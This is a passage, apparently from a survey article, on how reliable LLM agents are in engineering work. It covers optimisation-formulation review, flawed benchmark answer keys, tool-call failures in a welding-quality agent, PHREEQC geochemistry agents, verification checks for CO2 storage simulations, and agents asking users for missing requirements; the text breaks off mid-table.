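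*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the review among four specialists, for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the specialists raised no objection to 85.3% of 484 correct models, compared with 48.3% for a single reviewer with the same list of error types. On 6,292 real outputs that experts had labelled, the specialists' F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 0.62, against 0.52 for the single reviewer. Specialist roles added little when strong agents set up fluid simulations, but they seem to help a weaker model review a formulation.

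### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Most published scores in this field come from comparing a model's optimum with a reference answer, but a match doesn't prove that the formulation is right. In Li and Hai's experiment, 23.8% of the deliberate errors of detectable kinds left the optimum unchanged. Experts who labelled outputs for OptArgus found structural errors in up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimum for some language models.

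A benchmark's reference answer can also be wrong. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) had 11 experts check seven benchmarks by hand, with at least three experts confirming each error. The researchers then tested GPT-4o on the remaining items.

| Benchmark | Problems | Wrong items, at least | GPT-4o on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% | 38.1% |
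| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% | 61.2% |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 24.3% | 42.9% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | 23.7% | 57.7% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 21.7% | 73.6% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 16.0% | 48.4% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | 8.1% | 70.3% |

Some problem descriptions contradict themselves, omit numbers that the solver needs, or leave the objective unbounded, and some reference answers are wrong. Using an automatic check, Li and Hai also found that the official formulation and the official answer disagreed in 18 of 207 NL4OPT problems.

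If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 items are wrong, a flawless modeller should score around 46% on the original version, but Lian and colleagues report 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt. They may have used a corrected answer key, as some teams do, or some of the faulty items may still have a usable answer. The model may even have learned wrong answers from its training data. Until the reason for the higher score is known, the 66% can't be meaningfully compared with the 45% that Liu and colleagues report for Opt-Verifier on a benchmark of the same name.

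The published scores are not necessarily the "optimistic upper bounds" that Peran and colleagues call them, because a correct formulation can also be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Cleaning the benchmarks leaves few problems for comparing methods, with at most 46 remaining in IndustryOR. On these, the best method in Xiao and colleagues' comparison beat a plain GPT-4o prompt by 4.8 percentage points, or about two problems.

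### Work for paying clients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, avoid reference answers of this kind. Their 31 tasks come from consulting projects for which clients paid a total of $3.68 million. The agent receives the client's original documents and data, without identifying details, and can put questions to a simulated client. A hidden program then checks the delivered plans against the client's rules. A task counts as feasible only if the plans for all its test cases pass, and the overall score is

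share of feasible deliveries × average quality of the feasible ones

where a quality of 100% matches the solution that the original client accepted. Wang and colleagues ran 11 models five times on each task. These are five of them, all working in Claude Code:

| Model | Feasible | Quality when feasible | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 0.85 |
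| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 0.77 |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 0.44 |

The agents' feasible plans were about as good as the experts' plans, although each model's average covers only the tasks it solved. About 86% of the gap between Grok 4.6 and the experts came from plans that broke a rule or were never delivered. The comparison favours the experts. Their score is 1 by definition, and their plans are the versions that the client finally accepted, whereas the agents cannot correct a plan after the hidden check.

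Wang and colleagues also traced where the errors began. Code and delivery problems were the largest category for only two of the 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3. Among Claude Opus 5's errors, 42.7% concerned fixed constraints, the same kind of rule as the workshop's sales limit. Among Grok 4.6's, 69.0% concerned the objective or the treatment of uncertainty.

These success rates are far higher than those on RetailOpt-190. The agents are newer, they can run and test their code, and they can ask about missing facts. The standard is also different, because the hidden check accepts any plan that follows the client's rules, whatever formulation produced it. An agent can therefore omit a constraint and still pass if that constraint is slack in the test data. A client who wants to run the same code on next month's orders would also need the formulation checked.

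## Sequencing many tool calls: a welding-quality agent

Many factory questions take dozens of small tool calls to answer. The agent has to make every call, match each result to the right part and combine the results by the right rule. A November 2026 study by Ajenifujah and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors separates errors in these steps from errors in the tools themselves.

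### Questions about a batch of welds

Ultrasonic welding clamps two pieces of metal together and vibrates one against the other about 20,000 times a second until they bond without melting. Battery makers use it to join electrical contacts. The vibrating tool wears, and dirt on the metal weakens the joint, but both problems are hard to see during production. The team's existing monitoring program infers them from four sensors. For each weld, which the study calls a cycle, it classifies the tool as new, worn or damaged and the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

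The agent can reach this program only through ten tools. Three of them search files, `load_cycle` loads the data for one weld, and the other six, such as `classify`, read whichever weld is loaded. Five of the six main questions concern the same eight welds:

- Which has the highest probability of a worn tool?
- Which has the highest confidence in its surface class?
- Which has the largest displacement signal?
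- Which is the first on the list whose tool is not new?
- How many have a tool classification with a confidence below 99%?

The sixth question asks which sensor differs most between two welds.

The team computed the answer key by applying each rule directly to the monitoring program's output. On conditions missing from its training data, that program classified 92% of tools correctly but only 57% of surfaces. An agent that faithfully reports a wrong classification still gets full marks, so the scores reflect only the agent's own errors.

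In July 2026, six models answered each question three times. The team also wrote nine versions of three of the questions and ran each version three times on each model.

| Model | Six questions, correct of 18 | Reworded questions, correct of 81 | Cost per reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | $0.32 |
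| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | $0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 58 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 44 | $0.05 |

The agents' scores on the six questions ranged from 39% for GPT-4.1 to 100%, and even 39% overstates GPT-4.1's ability. The right answer to the counting question is zero, so an agent that looked at only one weld could easily get it right. All 18 attempts at that question succeeded, as did 17 of the 18 comparisons of two welds. GPT-4.1 must therefore have earned at least five of its seven points on these two questions, and at most two of the twelve available on the other four.

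Opus 4.7's errors are less worrying than they look. All nine came from the question about the most worn tool, where five of the eight welds have a probability of almost exactly 1. The prompt said to settle ties by list order, but Opus treated a difference of about three billionths as real instead of as a tie.

### Fifteen failures

To find the causes, the team repeated the four questions that require going through the batch and recorded every value the tools returned. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed, 13 of them with the two GPT-4.1 models. Ten of the 15 were failures of *coverage*, in which the agent never obtained the value that decided the answer. Four were failures of *combination*, in which it had that value but named the wrong weld. In the remaining failure, it invented arguments for a tool.

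GPT-4.1 made the most common mistake when it tried to find the first weld whose tool was not new. The list begins with weld 12798, and the right answer is the fourth, 12891. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loaded and classified the welds one at a time and stopped at the fourth. GPT-4.1 loaded all eight at once. Each load replaced the previous one, so only the last weld, 12970, was still loaded when the agent made its single call to `classify`. It then answered 12798, which it had never classified. It did the same in all three runs, using only 9 of its 60 permitted tool calls each time.

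Nine of the 15 failures followed this pattern, in which the agent loaded eight welds in a row and then named the first weld on the list. Ajenifujah and colleagues don't explain why the agent picks the first. It may read eight times after loading, get the last weld's values each time, and treat them as an eight-way tie. On two of the questions, the prompt's rule for ties is to choose the first weld on the list. The first weld is also the right answer to the surface question, so the same mistake can earn a point there.

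o4-mini's failure looked quite different. The tool that summarises the sensors takes no arguments, but in seven of eight calls the model passed it a set of made-up sensor values. The harness rejected each of these calls with an error message, and the agent named a weld anyway. On the reworded questions it made 87 such calls.

A simple check in the harness could catch most of these failures. The request lists the welds, so the harness could reject any answer given before the agent has a valid reading for each one. This would have flagged the ten coverage failures and the invented arguments, but not the four wrong combinations. The check would need an exception for the "first weld" question, where a good agent stops early.

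### Parallel calls and stateful tools

GPT-4.1 could load eight welds at once because many models can request several tool calls in a single turn. *W&D* (2026), a paper on research agents, explains that these *parallel calls* reduce waiting time and the number of turns, and therefore the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for). OpenAI's models may make parallel calls by default, and developers can limit them to one call per turn, according to an announcement on the company's forum.

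Parallel calls are safe only if none depends on another. *ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes two strict kinds of dependency. A call may need a value that only an earlier call can return, or a state that an earlier call sets up. Reading a weld depends on state, because the right weld has to be loaded first. Each of the eight loads erases the state that the previous one set up, so the loads are not independent, even though each needs only a number from the request.

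In October 2026, Ajenifujah and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 through the six questions ten more times under each setting. It answered 25 of 60 correctly with parallel calls on and all 60 with them off. Turning parallel calls off doesn't prevent the original mistake, because the agent could still load eight welds over eight turns before reading any. Perhaps it stopped doing so because it now received the result of each load before choosing the next call. The results show that GPT-4.1 could apply the rules, and that its poor score in July came largely from batching its calls.

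Another remedy is to change the welding tools, which are *stateful*, meaning that the result of a call depends on earlier calls. To classify a weld, the agent calls `load_cycle(12891)` and then `classify("tool")`. A *stateless* tool would take the weld's number in every call, as in `classify(12891, "tool")`. The agent would then need about half as many calls, and it could make all eight in parallel and in any order, with each result belonging to the weld named in its call. The team used stateful tools because its existing monitoring code works that way, and it is now testing stateless ones.

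Building a simulation model is harder to make stateless, because each command changes the model that the next one works on. According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), failures with stateful tools often start with a wrong argument, which corrupts the state and leads to calls that can't recover. One system it covers, SagaLLM, groups calls into transactions that it can undo. MarkovSim, the Abaqus system, gets a similar benefit by trying each step on a temporary copy of the model.

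### What a short script would do

Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a short script can answer all their questions exactly, which is how they computed the answer key. To find the first weld whose tool is not new, the script classifies each weld in order and stops at the first match, so it can't skip a weld or attach a result to the wrong one.

Unlike a script, the agent can answer questions in ordinary language that nobody has programmed in advance. Each question costs the factory 2 to 32 cents and takes 12 to 41 seconds on average, and some of the answers are wrong. The agent therefore makes more sense for questions that are unlikely to recur than for those that come up on every shift, which a script should handle.

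An agent can also write the script itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a mode in which the model writes a short program that makes the tool calls, processes the results and returns only what is needed for the answer. A correct loop in that program would prevent the coverage failures, although the model could still misread the question. The welding study did not test this approach.

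### Where a chain breaks in geochemistry

A welding question repeats the same few calls, whereas a PHREEQC question requires the agent to write an input file, run it, find the right number in a long report and choose an answer. PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of water in contact with minerals and gases. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions based on 21 scenarios, with at most 24 steps per question.

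*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by largely the same team. They checked the questions by running them and dropped 42 as defective. On the other 158, none of the six models scored above 46% without the simulator. With it, the five Claude and GPT models scored between 57% and 92%.

The original study also warned that the simulator made agents miss 10 to 32 questions that the same model had answered correctly without it. Most of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, not knowledge that the simulator disrupted. Without the simulator, the five models scored between 27% and 42%, and choosing the most common letter every time would have scored 31.5%. If the correct answers were luck, an agent with the simulator should do about as well on those questions as on any others, which is roughly what happened. Claude Opus 4.6 answered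 83.3% of them correctly and scored 83.5% overall, and GPT-5.2 answered 56.4% correctly and scored 54.0% overall. Only GPT-5.4 did noticeably worse on them, at 64.8% against 72.5% overall.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the follow-up could re-run all of the agents' 11,007 simulations and find where each attempt went wrong. The table covers the 137 questions with numerical answers. Each percentage is a share of the attempts that passed the previous stage. In some runs the harness pasted the simulator's report into the conversation, and in others it saved the report as a file with a table of contents.

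| Model | Report | A simulation gave the right value | The agent saw the value | The agent answered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | File | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | File | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | File | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
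| GPT-5.1 | File | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

Small losses at each stage compound. With a file, GPT-5.2's rates for the three stages multiply to 47% (0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824), compared with 60% when the report is in the conversation.

Agents fail most often at the first stage, mainly because they write input that runs but describes the wrong chemistry, a kind of error they often make with other solvers too. In 926 of 1,039 such failures, none of the agent's simulations produced any of the four answer options, which was a sign that the input might be wrong. On a sample of 75 questions, a person with eight years of PHREEQC experience answered 60 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and declined the other 13 because no option matched the simulation. The agents were told to correct their input in that situation, but had no way to decline.

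### Answering from the wrong file

A PHREEQC report can run to 847,000 characters, so saving long reports as files keeps the conversation short. But using files lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 8, while the Claude models and GPT-5.4 showed no clear net change. Because the drop for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, in a follow-up test the agent continued from the same point in 131 of that model's finished simulations, with the report either in a file or in the conversation. The agent scored 9.4 points lower with files, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

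The original study attributed the drop to weaker models having trouble navigating a structured report. The follow-up found that the GPT models didn't open the report in 42% to 60% of attempts. They answered instead from a second file that they had told the simulator to write, which gives the same quantities to more decimal places. In one question about the acidity of a solution, the report gives a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gives 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

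Telling the models to take the answer from the report raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73% to 82%. With this instruction, the GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time when the right value was in their input. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help.

A difference of 0.001 in pH rarely matters outside a multiple-choice test. A more serious problem is that the agent sometimes answered from its own file even though the file contained a different quantity from the one in the question.

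Gemini 3 Flash Preview used up its 24 steps without an answer on 80 of the 158 questions when it worked with files, compared with 33 when the report was in the conversation. When it did answer, it was nearly always right in both cases.

### Conversations that grow with every call

The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the total amount of text grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If each call adds a tokens, then n calls send about

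a × n² / 2

tokens in all. In the welding study, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an average of 75,608 tokens per reworded question and wrote only 1,583. Simulation jobs are much longer. Lei and colleagues describe a MarkovSim run that built and solved a model of a thin hemispherical shell in 789 model calls. If each call had added 1,000 tokens to a single conversation, it would have ended at about 789,000 tokens, and the run would have sent some 311 million in total.

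MarkovSim avoids this by starting a new conversation whenever the agent begins to write, check or repair a step. Each conversation opens with about 11,000 tokens, which include the agent's instructions, the plan for the current step and a list of what the Abaqus model contains so far. Scripts, check results and notes on failed attempts go into files that the agent can open when it needs them. A separate agent searches the software manual and returns only the answer.

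The conversation never exceeded 47,000 tokens in the 789-call run, so the total was below 37 million. It stayed under 55,000 in all 18 runs, the longest of which took 1,144 calls.

This remedy could have a drawback, because the agent that builds the model gets only the plan for the current step, not the original specification. Of the eight faults that got into the accepted model, two came from plans that lacked a detail needed later. Another two, including the units mismatch that ended one run, came from steps that were sound separately but conflicted with each other. An agent with the full history might have caught the mismatch, or might have missed it among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Lei and colleagues did not run a version that kept the full conversation, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. They recommend fixed checks that compare one step with another, which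 could catch a units mismatch even if the agent misses it.

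## Checking results before accepting them: carbon dioxide storage simulations

Carbon dioxide can be kept out of the atmosphere by injecting it into porous rock deep underground, beneath a layer of dense *caprock* that stops it from rising. Regulators assess such projects partly using simulations of where the gas will go and how the pressure will deform the rock. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a Stanford University system that sets up and runs these simulations from a plain-language request. Before accepting a result, the system runs a fixed series of checks, and it withholds acceptance if any check fails or lacks the data it needs.

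### Dividing the work between the model and ordinary code

The simulator is GEOS, an open-source program for fluid flow and rock deformation underground. Its input, called a *deck*, is one or more XML files. The format has about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases. In a test by Ho, Liu and colleagues (*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, 2026), a geoscientist new to GEOS took about three hours to write a simple deck. A GEOS developer estimated that a complicated one takes even an experienced user a couple of days.

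In the Stanford system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the work that requires interpretation. It extracts the requested values, writes any part of the deck for which no rule exists, and diagnoses error messages. Ordinary code does everything the team could write down as a rule. It converts units, assigns materials to regions, calculates starting pressures, builds wells and injection schedules, runs GEOS and performs the checks. Fixed rules also determine which stage comes next. The team split the work this way partly because, in SimulCost, a plain scan often used less computation than a model's trial and error.

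The code always treats the same input the same way, and an engineer can read the rule behind any value it calculates. But somebody has to write new rules for each new kind of physics. To simulate rock with three faults where friction resists sliding, the team added rules for the initial stress and for how easily fluid flows along a fault. The system then built and ran one of these simulations in 10.9 minutes without human help, and the stored carbon dioxide came within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. No fault slipped or opened in this single run, so the run did not test the harder part of the physics.

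### Why valid input was not enough

The main experiment used two problems. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide already in the rock rises. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide into rock full of brine while another withdraws fluid. The system attempted each problem ten times under each of four settings, making 80 attempts in total.

| Setting | Structurally valid decks, of 20 | Accepted results, of 20 |
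|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 0 |
| With documentation, example decks and instructions | 20 | 0 |
| Also with code that corrects the deck's structure | 20 | 0 |
| Also with code that calculates dependent values | 20 | 20 |

Documentation and examples taught the model GEOS's format, but many values in a deck depend on other values. The pressure underground, for example, comes from the weight of the brine above:

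p = p₀ + ρgh

where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density of the brine, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. At a depth of 2 km, a density of 1,000 kg/m³ gives 19.7 MPa and a density of 1,100 kg/m³ gives 21.7 MPa. An injection well needs a higher pressure than the surrounding rock, and the request limited it to less than 1.2 times the rock's pressure. A well pressure of 21 MPa would therefore be fine with the lighter brine and too low to inject anything with the heavier one. The structure check can't tell the difference, because GEOS's format allows either number.

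Without the calculating code, all ten plume attempts failed to reproduce the requested starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts broke the required relationship between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth exceeded a pressure limit before the simulation started. With the code, which takes the density from the fluid model selected in the deck, every attempt passed.

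The table shows no benefit from correcting the structure, but only because the team added this step before the calculations. In a separate comparison, the team kept the calculations and processed the same 20 decks with and without the corrections. All 20 passed with the corrections, and 9 passed without them. Most of the 11 that failed lacked a supporting calculation that the new well settings needed.

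The jump from 0 to 20 probably overstates how much an agent needs such code. The team developed its rules on these same two problems. It also disabled repair, so the model never saw which check had failed and could not recalculate. A coding agent that can run Python might well calculate the pressure correctly on a second attempt.

Ho and colleagues found a similar gap between structure and values with DeepSeek V4 Flash running in Claude Code. When they added a structure validator and a short reference sheet, the number of attempts that failed mainly because of a missing section fell from 6 to 3 out of 51, while the number that failed mainly because of a wrong value fell only from 12 to 11. On ten harder tasks not used in development, their best version raised the average similarity to an expert's deck from 0.72 to 0.79, largely by preventing empty or unreadable decks.

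### The five checks

The Stanford system checks structure, admissibility and input fidelity before GEOS runs, and physics and output fidelity afterwards.

| Check | Question | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does the deck follow GEOS's format? | An attribute that GEOS no longer supports |
| Admissibility | Are the values possible, and do they fit together? | A negative density for solid rock |
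| Input fidelity | Does the deck match the request? | Injection at 10 kg/s instead of 2 kg/s |
| Physics | Does the computed result obey physical constraints? | A porosity of 1.8, which means more pore space than rock |
| Output fidelity | Do the saved results match the request or a reference? | Solver settings that shift the result by 8.6% |

The team produced the last error deliberately, by making the first time step a thousand times longer and switching off a feature that stabilises the solver. The simulation finished and passed the physics check, but its results differed from those of the original run by up to 8.6%, above the 1% limit. A user with a new problem has no original run to compare with, so repeating the simulation with shorter time steps would be a more practical check.

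### An injection that never stopped

During development, one request specified injection at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The total should have been

2 kg/s × 1,460 days × 86,400 s/day = 252,288,000 kg

The decks that the model generated used 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop the injection. At 10 kg/s until the last day, the total would be about 3.15 billion kg, or 12.5 times the requested amount. These simulations still passed the mass-conservation check, which compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected in the simulation, because the two figures matched even though both were far too high.

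Code now builds the injection schedule from the request. The input check compares the rate and stopping time with the request. The output check requires the stored mass at day 1,460 to be within 1% of 252,288,000 kg and to stay nearly constant afterwards. Five later runs passed, with errors of less than one part in a million. The team wrote these checks in response to this scheduling error, so the five runs confirm the fix but don't show how many other scheduling errors the checks would miss.

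*False Summit and Silent Drift* reports similar failures in simulations of graphene growing from a gas. In one, the mass balance was accurate almost to the computer's rounding limit, but graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast. In another, the gas entered at 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and the error remained through 13 further prompts because the check tested only the shape of the flow. A hand calculation from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width gives the correct speed.

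### Seven deliberate errors

Taverniers and colleagues tested the later checks alone by putting seven errors, one at a time, into a valid deck and skipping the checks before the run. Four of the errors, including a negative stiffness, stopped GEOS at startup. The physics check caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8. The decks with the other two errors ran to completion and passed the later checks.

One of the decks had a negative density for the solid rock. The physics check missed the error because it checks only the fluid's density. In normal use, the admissibility check rejects this deck before the simulation runs.

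The other gave the caprock the same permeability as the storage rock, so it no longer formed a seal. That permeability is reasonable for rock, and the results matched those of the correct deck, perhaps because too little carbon dioxide had reached the caprock to make a difference. Like a missing constraint that does not affect an optimum, the error stays hidden until conditions change. In a real storage project it could be the most serious of the seven, because the caprock has to hold the gas long after the simulated period.

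Only a comparison with the request can catch this error, but the system's general permeability check is too loose to do so. A deck passes if any one of its permeabilities, regardless of layer, is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. The two problems in the main experiment had additional checks on layers and materials, but a new problem would need its own checks.

### Where the expected values come from

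An input check can be very reliable if it has the right values to compare with. The program that Song and colleagues wrote for MOOSE flagged 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate errors and reported the other 27 as unresolved or unreadable, so it accepted none. It raised no false alarms on 962 harmless rewrites. But those tests used specifications written by experts, and the program guided repairs less reliably when the specification came from a model's reading of the request. The Stanford system also uses a language model to extract values from the request, so a misread injection rate could end up in both the deck and the check.

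Some values are missing from the request. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) describe JutulGPT, an agent for simulating oil and gas reservoirs that used GPT-5.2. They treat a completed run as proof of physical validity, because their simulator finishes only if it conserves mass and its equations converge. The agent logged its assumptions but didn't mention that the simulator treats fluids as compressible by default. A second agent then rebuilt the model from the first agent's technical report and made the fluids incompressible. Both simulations ran and looked plausible, but water and oil formed a patchy mixture in the original, while the water quickly sank beneath the oil in the rebuilt version.

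Similarly, the Stanford system's log records the defaults that the code supplies but not the values that the language model chose, because the model's values look the same in the finished deck as values from the request.

Human experts also leave choices unrecorded. In *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (2025), 18 groups submitted valid results for a shared set of storage problems. Unreported human choices in setting up and running the simulations affected the results at least as much as the computational choices the groups reported.

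Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's GEOS deck for one of those problems and compared seven quantities with the official GEOS results. Over the simulated 1,000 years, the error was 1.6% for the amount of mobile carbon dioxide in one region, but 50% to 168% for the other six quantities. The cause is unclear, but it may be the code that extracts these quantities from the saved results. If so, any output check that uses that code could also be wrong.

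### Repairs that change one thing

An early version of the system repaired decks by rewriting them. In one case, GEOS had issued warnings about *events*, the entries that schedule what the simulator does and when. The rewritten deck produced no warnings, but it lacked the event that drove the solver, and GEOS exited without computing any time steps.

For a deck that the user supplies, the system now allows only small edits:

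1. If the team has already written a correction for the error, the code applies it.
2. Otherwise, the language model reads the request, the deck and the error log, and proposes one edit. It must identify exactly which attribute or element it wants to change, and it may delete an element only if nothing else refers to it.
3. The code tries the edit on a copy and checks the structure, the physical constraints and whether all required content is still there. If the edit fails, the current deck stays as it is.
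4. If the edit passes, GEOS runs again. The system doesn't repeat an edit that failed to fix the same error, and it allows at most 20 attempts. If the problem appeared only in the checks after a run, the limit is two.

The rules are looser for decks that the system generated itself. The model may return a revised deck, and the code rejects it if the revision removes certain solvers, initial conditions, required sections or all the wells. This check might not stop the model from removing events, although later checks would still reject a simulation that computed nothing.

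The team tested repair on three defects in supplied decks. Two were references to parts that didn't exist, and the third was a missing table describing how easily gas flows through rock that also contains brine. Each defect stopped GEOS when repair was off. With repair on, one edit fixed each deck, and the results passed every check. The system also left two valid decks unchanged.

The team chose these three defects because the system already had a way to repair them, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones. All three also produced error messages, so the experiment did not test whether the system can repair a silent error that only a fidelity check reveals.

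### When the system stops for an expert

The Stanford system hands over to an expert when it runs out of repair attempts, or when the input deck conflicts with the request and no predefined correction applies. It also stops if it detects an ambiguity that no rule resolves. It doesn't replace a requested value with a more convenient one, and it saves its progress so it can continue after the expert intervenes.

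Because a failed check triggers these rules, they don't depend on the language model deciding to ask for help, which it may rarely do. Ho and colleagues removed details from their GEOS tasks and let the agent consult a supervisor, played by another language model that had the full description. The agent did so in only 2 of 64 trials and usually copied values from example decks instead. However, the rules can't respond to an error that none of the checks covers.

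The system can also recognise an impossible request before it writes a deck. The version of GEOS that the team used can't combine a fault created at the start of the run with a well inside the model. A deck that combines them passes the structure check, but GEOS stops before the first time step. The user could build the fault into the mesh beforehand or replace the well with a simpler source of carbon dioxide. In the test, the request ruled out both alternatives, and the system sent it to a human straight away. This avoids pointless repairs and the risk that the system drops the well just to make the simulation run.

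The test covered only this conflict, which the team had already found by running GEOS and had written a rule for. An unfamiliar conflict would probably appear first as a failed run, and the system would try to repair it before calling an expert.

### Checking through a separate path

Taverniers and colleagues also tested a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a reviewer on 12 pairs of decks. Each pair had a valid deck and a copy that contradicted the request in a way the existing checks didn't cover. The reviewer found all 12 contradictions but approved only 1 of the 12 valid decks and sent the other 11 to a human. At these rates, if one deck in ten were faulty, an expert would have to look at more than 90 of every 100 decks to find 10 faults. The team had decided in advance that the reviewer must approve at least 11 of the valid decks, so they left it out of the main system.

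A checker in a business agent had the opposite weakness. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates an agent made by Dastidar's own company, Leni. In its spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 writes formulas with a software library that doesn't calculate them, so the model can't see the resulting values. LibreOffice then recalculates the workbook, and a small model trained for this job compares the values with the request. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus corrects the workbook and the check runs again.

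The check ran on 397 workbooks, of which 40 contained errors. It flagged 8 of those 40 and none of the 357 correct workbooks. Opus then repaired 6 of the 8. The whole system scored 91.25% on 400 tasks, compared with 80.25% for Opus with a minimal prompt. The check accounted for only 1.5 of the 11 percentage points gained, and better prompts and other parts of the harness accounted for the rest.

Dastidar gives a condition for when checking and correcting improves accuracy:

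(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Here p is the share of results that are right before the check, c is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. On the right side, f is the share of correct results that the check flags, and b is the chance that an attempted correction makes one of those results wrong. For the spreadsheets, the left side is about 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5%, and the right side is zero because there were no false alarms. The Stanford reviewer's false alarms didn't spoil any valid decks either, because those decks went to a human unchanged. The false alarms did take up expert time, which the formula leaves out.

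When Opus checked its own workbooks in place of the small model, the number of successful repairs fell from 6 to 2. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalise its own mistakes. The comparison is weak evidence for this because it uses single runs and the small model also had special training for the task. Dastidar did not test a general model that hadn't written the workbook, which would help separate the effects of independence and training.

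Recalculating a workbook shows a formula's value, but the checker still has to judge whether it is what the user wanted. If the request determines the number, as it does for the 252,288,000 kg of carbon dioxide, ordinary code can compare the two values.

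## Asking the human for missing requirements

Code can check the total mass of injected carbon dioxide only if the request includes the injection rate and the stopping time. If the user leaves one out, the agent has to ask for it. The agents that Ho and colleagues tested on GEOS rarely asked. Larger studies of this behaviour from 2026 cover planning, databases and software rather than engineering simulation, but the missing facts are similar.

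### When a request is complete

Suppose a courier has one delivery 1 km west of the depot and another 3 km east of it, on the same road. If the courier must return to the depot, the trip is 8 km in either order. If the trip can end at the last delivery, it is 5 km when the courier goes west first and 7 km when the courier goes east first. An agent that assumes a round trip calculates 8 km for both orders, so it may pick the 7 km route when the courier doesn't need to return.

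Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, call a request complete if every plausible way of filling in the missing facts gives the same formulation. In symbols,

|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

where P is the request plus the conversation so far, B(P) is the set of plausible ways to complete it, and φ is the structure of the resulting formulation. The courier's request allows two structures, one with a return leg and one without, so it is incomplete.

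Ge and colleagues built the OR-Clarify benchmark by taking complete optimisation problems and withholding about half of the eligible facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions. They kept the numbers visible and didn't withhold anything a reader could infer. For example, a reader can infer that a factory's 15,000 production hours are an upper limit, but not whether a demand for 1,000 units is a firm obligation or one that the factory can meet late. The benchmark contains 100 requests with 178 missing facts, 158 of which the team rated as important.

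The agent has up to 20 turns to question a simulated user, a language model that knows the facts withheld from the agent but answers only what it is asked. An attempt succeeds if the agent asks about every important missing fact before it says it is ready to build the model. With plain instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, the highest rate among four models.

Many attempts fail because the agent declares itself ready too early (*premature stopping*). The agent may also make a *silent assumption*, such as stating, without asking, that every vehicle returns to the depot. If nobody corrects the assumption, it becomes an unnoticed error in the formulation.

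### Interviews, gap lists and multiple choice

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system that interviews the user before doing any modelling. The system asks at most one question per turn and continues until the objective, decisions, constraints and data needs are clear. It then shows the user a summary to correct.

In a supply-chain test, the agent assumed that costs, revenues and storage limits changed from month to month and that the warehouses started with stock. The user saw these assumptions in the summary and corrected them. But Xie had specified the whole problem beforehand, so the user presumably knew what to look for.

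InterOPT, Ge and colleagues' own method, works in two stages on every turn:

1. A language model looks for gaps in the request, for instance in the objective, the time limits or whether a rule is strict. It adds up to three to a running list.
2. The model decides whether to ask or stop. If it asks, it drafts three questions, each about a gap on the list that it hasn't raised yet, and picks the one most likely to matter. It may also stop while gaps remain on the list.

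Ge and colleagues compared InterOPT with several other methods, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. They adapted the questioning parts of ORPilot, GATE (an earlier method that looks for informative questions) and a school-scheduling agent from *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026). Another method adds a reviewer that can reject the agent's decision to stop. In the multiple-choice setting, the agent offers three answers with each question.

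| Setting | Method | Found every important fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
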